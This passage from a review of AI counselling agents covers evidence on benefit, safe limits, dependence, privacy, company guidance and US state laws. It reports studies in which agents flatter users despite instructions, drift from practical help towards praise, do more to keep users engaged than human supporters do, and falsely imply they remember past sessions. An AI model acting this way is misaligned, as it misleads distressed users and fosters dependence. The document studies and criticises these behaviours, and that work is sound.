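If the budget allows only 200 people, it would be better to drop the two one-reply groups and compare the two longer conversations. That study couldn't show whether many turns draw out deeper disclosure than one, but it would have about a 94% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the styles. It could also run for several sessions, as Lee and colleagues' study did, to test whether any difference lasts after the novelty wears off.

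Whatever the size of the effect, researchers should contact participants the next day and ask whether they wish they had written less. People can disclose a lot late at night to a program that keeps asking questions, then regret it in the morning.

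## Testing for benefit and setting limits

Getting a client to open up is at most a means of helping them. A client can tell an agent about a fear they have never mentioned to anyone and feel no better the following week. Bucher, Egger and colleagues (2025), in *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, reviewed 55 studies of language models in mental health care and found that most tested technical feasibility and only a few examined therapeutic outcomes.

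Studies with real clients often measure engagement but not benefit. In *CA+* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2025), 24 people used a counselling agent over three days. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average, against 14 with a simpler agent, and clients rated the counselling relationship 47% higher. The extra 14 minutes may have helped clients, but an agent that made it hard to leave would also have long sessions.

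### One conversation with a smoker

MIBot is a motivational interviewing agent for smokers who are ambivalent about quitting. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers and clinicians in Toronto wrote its prompt together. GPT-4o counselled either a simulated smoker or a researcher playing one, the clinicians read the transcripts, and the team revised the prompt. Most of the revisions slowed the pace of the counselling. Early versions wrote too much, guessed how much people smoked, brought up smoking before building any rapport, and moved to planning too soon.

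The team then paid 106 smokers to talk to MIBot once, for a median of 19 minutes. The smokers rated three things from 0 to 10:

| Average rating | Before | Just after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Confidence was the main measure because it predicts quitting best. After a week, it had risen for about 60% of the smokers and fallen for about 14%. The rise in readiness was small enough to be due to chance.

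The study had no control group, so the conversation may not have caused the rise in confidence. The recruitment method makes this more likely. The researchers started with 159 smokers and mostly kept those who rated their confidence at 5 or below. People picked for a low score tend to score higher the next time, whatever happens in between. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought would get them paid. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial against a simpler digital tool.

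Compared with humans, MIBot did better in ratings of its transcripts than in ratings by its clients. An automatic rater classified 98% of its statements as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of good human demonstrations. But the smokers it counselled gave it an average of 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46. Only 11% of the smokers gave MIBot full marks, compared with 48% for the nurses.

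### Worksheets, a chatbot and a robot

*LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups, with 38 university students in all. For 15 days, they did CBT exercises on a web worksheet, with a chatbot, or with a small crocheted robot that spoke the chatbot's replies aloud. The exercises covered challenging distorted thoughts and finding ways to cope. They were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the last seven. Both the chatbot and the robot ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

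| | Worksheet | Chatbot | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in general distress over 15 days (points on a 45-item questionnaire) | 17.8 | about 2 | 8.8 |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell reliably during the session | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Optional days on which students did an exercise | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Of the three versions, students used the chatbot most in the optional week, although the differences in use could be chance. The chatbot group's distress hardly changed. The worksheet group never felt reliably calmer straight after an exercise but improved most over the two weeks. A ranking based on how students felt at the end of a session would have put the worksheet last.

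The groups were tiny, and Kian and colleagues tested each group's change in distress against its own starting point instead of comparing the groups. By a rough calculation from their published intervals, the worksheet group improved about 17 points more than the chatbot group, plus or minus about 16, and the robot group improved about 7 points more than the chatbot group, plus or minus 15. The difference between the robot and chatbot groups could easily be chance. The chatbot group also started out less distressed, which left it less room to improve.

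The interviews suggest why a worksheet might do well. Several students said that seeing their thoughts written down helped them catch the illogical ones. Others wanted follow-up questions, which a worksheet can't provide. The chatbot could ask them, but one student found it "very focused on just negative emotions", and another left some sessions more upset after thinking about problems that hadn't been on their mind. Users also complained that the chatbot gave generic advice and ended conversations too early.

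### Trials that change one thing

Complete treatments delivered by software help some people. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and finds an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations over the control groups. Its eight studies of anxiety show almost no effect (0.03). *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which 210 patients either had access to a generative therapy chatbot or went on a waiting list. After a month, the patients with the chatbot had improved more. But these treatments combine questions with exercises, information, encouragement and daily attention, so the results don't show which part worked.

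A few trials come closer to testing benefit, but *Socrates 2.0* had no comparison group and CounselLLM's trial measured intentions minutes after a chat. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women. One group talked to GPT-4 with instructions to listen with empathy, without judgement and with care for trauma. A second talked to GPT-4 without those instructions, and a third was on a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly only in the first group. This is the best evidence so far that how an agent listens affects symptoms, but each group had only about 20 people and the instructions changed several things at once.

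Soh and colleagues' trial on career planning best isolates the effect of conversation. Young adults spent four days choosing a goal, finding an obstacle, planning steps and imagining their future. Half answered questions in a plain online form, and half discussed nearly identical questions with a GPT-4o agent. Both groups wrote about 1,400 words each. In the larger of two studies, which 224 people finished, those who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans, more doubtful and with a weaker sense of purpose than those who used the form. The differences were small, at 0.04 to 0.08 on a standardised scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The agent group also became a little more flexible about careers, which may help or hinder someone choosing one.

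In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) then examined all 17,930 messages in the trial's conversations to find out why. They had two people code a sample, checked language models against those codes, and used the models to code the rest. The agent praised people in 52% of its messages despite an instruction not to validate everything. People who got more praise did no worse, though, so flattery doesn't seem to be the cause.

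Asking people to decide was the one behaviour linked to a worse outcome. Each activity required a decision, such as picking one obstacle to work on. The form prompted for this once. The agent almost always asked again when someone gave an answer like "a combination of both", and the commitments people made on the second attempt were the weakest in the collection. People who received more of these demands ended with more doubt about their plans (a standardised coefficient of 0.25), even after adjustment for their initial doubt.

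This is still a correlation. Undecided people prompt more demands and may end up more doubtful anyway, and the link wasn't reliable in the smaller study. But it matches a familiar fault of Socratic agents. Suppose the client who froze in a meeting answers "What will you do next month?" with "Maybe present half of it, or maybe not." Asking again for a choice would treat an honest answer as a failure to answer. Nepal and colleagues recommend that agents limit how often they ask for a decision and accept it when the person declines.

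No published trial seems to have isolated the effect of Socratic questions or reflections on symptoms from that of the rest of a counselling agent. A trial could compare the full agent with otherwise identical versions that lack only the questions or only the reflections. It should also include a worksheet group, since a worksheet costs almost nothing, and a group that only fills in the questionnaires, to show how much people improve with time alone. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) included a questionnaire-only group. Researchers should follow clients for months and report how many got worse, because an average hides this.

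### What personal conversations do to the agent

Developers usually test an agent on single messages or short exchanges, but its replies also depend on what the client has told it earlier. Kwok and colleagues tested this by generating conversations between simulated users and four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They ended each conversation with the same kind of message but varied how personal the earlier messages were. They scored the replies on 26 behaviours, such as showing empathy or agreeing too readily.

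Replies differed reliably in 14% of comparisons. The behaviour that changed most often was whether the model accepted or challenged the user's account of a situation, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. In one example, the user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. The model called this a smart way to manage their energy after a conversation that had gradually become personal, but a "shield" against what the user really felt after one that had been very personal throughout.

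Neither reply is obviously wrong. A human counsellor would also remember the earlier conversation, and might guess that climbing was a way to avoid something. But the user hadn't said so, and a model that makes this guess without checking it is diagnosing rather than reflecting. A clarifying reframe ("Is climbing partly a way of not thinking about it?") would let the user say no.

The total amount of personal disclosure seemed to matter more than the single deepest moment or the order of disclosures. The effect also faded slowly. Kwok and colleagues had users confide something painful and then return to small talk. Of 38 differences in behaviour at the end of the painful part, 30 were still detectable four messages later, at a bit over half their original size. One user mentioned panic attacks, then moved on to practical matters. When they said they needed to find a project's marking criteria,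 GPT-5.6 Sol told them what to do if searching set off another attack.

This could come across as care or as an unwelcome reminder, and testing with simulated users couldn't show which. Human supporters in a separate collection of conversations dropped the subject more readily. In one, a supporter sympathised with a student's fear of failing a test and, once the student had moved on to the result, simply asked for the score.

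Another change is a drift from practical help towards praise. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, the model told the 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant that he would be an amazing dad when he was asking what to buy and where to find parenting courses. That conversation was chosen to illustrate a pattern in more than 6,200 replies. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate how distressed it took the user to be. As the estimate rose from none to moderate or worse, the share of replies that taught the user something fell from 36% to 8% in one model. Teaching also fell in a second model, but validation rose steeply only in the first. Both models were small.

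Together, the two studies suggest a test for any counselling agent. The developer can ask a question that needs a practical answer at the start of a conversation, ask it again after ten painful messages, and check whether the second answer still contains the practical help.

An instruction to challenge the client may not prevent the drift. In the career trial, one version of the prompt told the agent to ask gently challenging questions, and an earlier version did not. The agent challenged people in about 1% of its messages under both. It followed rules a program could check, such as a length limit, far better than rules about manner. Nepal and colleagues suggest having a second model write one counterpoint per session, then counting how many reach the user. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but the only way to find out is to count how often they challenge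 people.

### When to stop exploring

Sometimes another question is the wrong reply however well the agent phrases it. The table gives five cases, two of them involving the client who froze:

| Situation | A reply that keeps exploring | A better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal intent | "What makes tonight feel different?" | "Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight? If you are, please call a crisis line or emergency services now. I can help you find the number." |
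| Delusional belief | "What have you noticed that tells you they can hear your thoughts?" | "That sounds frightening. I don't think they can hear them. Who could be with you today while you talk to a doctor?" |
| Details of a trauma | "What did he do next?" | "You don't have to go through it here. What would help you feel steadier right now?" |
| Repeated requests for reassurance | "What's the evidence that they thought less of you?" | "You've asked me this every night this week, and the relief hasn't lasted. I don't think another answer from me would help." |
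| A plain request for information | "What makes you ask about beta blockers?" | "Some people take them for stage fright. They aren't safe for everyone, for example many people with asthma, so ask a doctor or pharmacist." |

When a client may be suicidal, the agent needs to learn quickly whether they are in danger, and open questions are too slow for that. Clinicians ask directly about suicide, because research has found no sign that asking puts the idea in someone's head. If the person says yes, the agent should help them reach a human and encourage them to move away from anything they might use to harm themselves. It should keep replying until they have contacted someone, since a phone number followed by silence could feel like a dismissal. Access to earlier disclosures also helps the agent recognize danger. If a client once said that only their cat kept them going, "My sister's taking the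 cat" is alarming, and a safety check that covered only the latest message would miss it.

A reflective agent's usual techniques can make delusional beliefs worse. Reflecting the belief can sound like agreement, and asking about evidence invites the person to look for more support for it. Some specialist therapists use Socratic questioning with people who have psychosis, but they work over months, know the person's history and work alongside a medical team. An agent should respond to the fear, say briefly that it sees things differently and avoid an argument. It should then encourage the person to contact someone they trust and a doctor, urgently if they have stopped sleeping or feel they must act on the belief.

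A client who starts to describe an assault may want to tell someone, and the agent can listen, but it shouldn't ask for more detail. Trauma therapies that involve retelling the event do so in planned sessions, with a therapist who can tell when the person is becoming overwhelmed and help them recover before they leave. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against psychological debriefing to prevent or treat post-traumatic stress disorder. A text agent can't see the client shaking, and the client may be alone when the chat ends.

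Compulsive reassurance-seeking is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder and in health anxiety. Each answer brings relief, but the doubt returns and the person asks again. Socratic questions can become part of the cycle, because a client may go through the evidence every night as a ritual. The usual treatment helps people put up with the doubt without seeking an answer. A question such as "Did they think less of me?" deserves an ordinary conversation the first time a client asks it. An agent can recognise repetition only if it remembers earlier sessions, and without that memory it could unknowingly reassure the same client every night.

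A plain request for information is the easiest case and probably the most common. The agent should answer it, include any important warnings, and return to exploring only if the client wants to.

A developer can check for these cases outside the agent's main prompt. In MIBot, a second copy of GPT-4o checked each reply before the smoker saw it and triggered a rewrite if the reply might do harm. The developers set it to flag too many replies rather than too few, and no reply needed more than four rewrites. This covers only the agent's replies, so detecting risk in the client's messages requires a separate check. The career trial also suggests using fixed wording for emergencies. Its agent gave its scripted crisis message whenever the situation called for it, though this happened only a handful of times.

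### Dependence

An agent that is always available, patient and seemingly interested can become easier to talk to than any person. Research has linked heavy chatbot use with loneliness and emotional dependence, although this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Some of the appeal comes from how the models reply. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with human supporters and found that all eight did more to keep the user engaged.

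Small errors can also suggest a relationship that doesn't exist. The chatbot and robot in the CBT study had no memory of earlier sessions but sometimes said things like "Let's talk about this next time", and some students believed that the agents remembered past sessions. A developer can prevent this by giving the agent real memory or by making it say that it has none.

Time spent with the agent is a bad target for a counselling product, because it rises both when the agent is useful and when a client can't do without it. Better signs of benefit are whether clients talk to other people about their problem, use the techniques on their own and eventually need the agent less. One user of Socrates 2.0 stopped using it because they could ask themselves the questions by then. An agent can encourage clients to talk to others by asking, near the end of a session, whether anyone else knows what they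 have just said and whether they would like to tell someone.

### What happens to the disclosures

A good listening agent collects the information people least want others to see, and removing names isn't enough to protect it. Nepal and colleagues scanned every message in their collection for direct identifiers and found none, but they still refused to quote the conversations word for word, because a school, an employer and a relative's first name can together identify someone. Ali and colleagues published the de-identified transcripts of all 106 smokers, who had consented. Publishing transcripts helps other researchers, but it can't be undone.

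Physical privacy also matters. Kian and colleagues had students type to the robot partly so that nobody could overhear them, yet the robot spoke its replies aloud. Some students in the worksheet group gave up their exercises partly because they couldn't find a private place to do them.

A developer should store as little as the agent needs. Once a session ends, a short list of facts for the summary, or a case formulation like PsyProbe's, can replace the full transcript, and the client should be able to read, correct and delete it. Sending messages to another company's model creates a second copy, which the career researchers' provider kept for up to about 30 days to detect abuse. Clients should know all this before they write their first message, because later they may have said too much to change their mind. They should also know that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers clinics and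 insurers but usually not a chatbot that someone downloads for themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

Many people never open a counselling app and take their troubles to a general assistant instead. In October 2025, OpenAI made several points about emotional conversations more explicit in its *Model Spec* (2025), which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the model should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with distress. According to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health), models should also respond with empathy to signs of distress and encourage people to seek help from professionals and those close to them.

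OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard part of its safety tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the updated model followed the company's rules in 92% of tests involving psychosis, up from 27%. Compliance rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often the model fails in everyday use. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, and the scores don't show whether users fare better.

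Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model, Claude, to be very useful while also being honest, using good judgement and caring about others. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* says that Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. It focuses on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy.

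How often an assistant should disagree remains an open question. Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, mostly for safety reasons, and that users' tone became more positive as conversations went on. The rate may be low because most requests were reasonable, or because Claude often accepted beliefs that a counsellor would have gently questioned, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which. Neither company's guidance tells a general assistant to conduct therapy, so a developer who builds a Socratic agent on one of these models has to supply the method and test how it combines with the model's existing rules.

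### Laws on AI therapy

Several US states have gone further than company guidance and restricted AI therapy by law. These were the main state laws in force at the start of 2026:

| State | In force since | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers may not sell users' messages. |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI that is programmed to provide professional mental health care, or claim that their AI can do so. |
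| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users that they aren't human. |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a published procedure for suicidal users and extra protections for children, and people harmed by a breach can sue. |

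The Illinois and Nevada laws matter most to a counselling agent. Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation and Nevada up to $15,000. Both still allow professionals to use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Illinois also exempts self-help materials, such as worksheets, that don't claim to offer therapy, but the exemption may not cover a chatbot that works through the same worksheet. States are still adding rules, so a developer needs to check the current law in every state where clients live.

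Held and colleagues designed Socrates 2.0 in Chicago for use alongside therapy, but Illinois law forbids therapeutic conversations between AI and clients even when a licensed therapist has recommended them.
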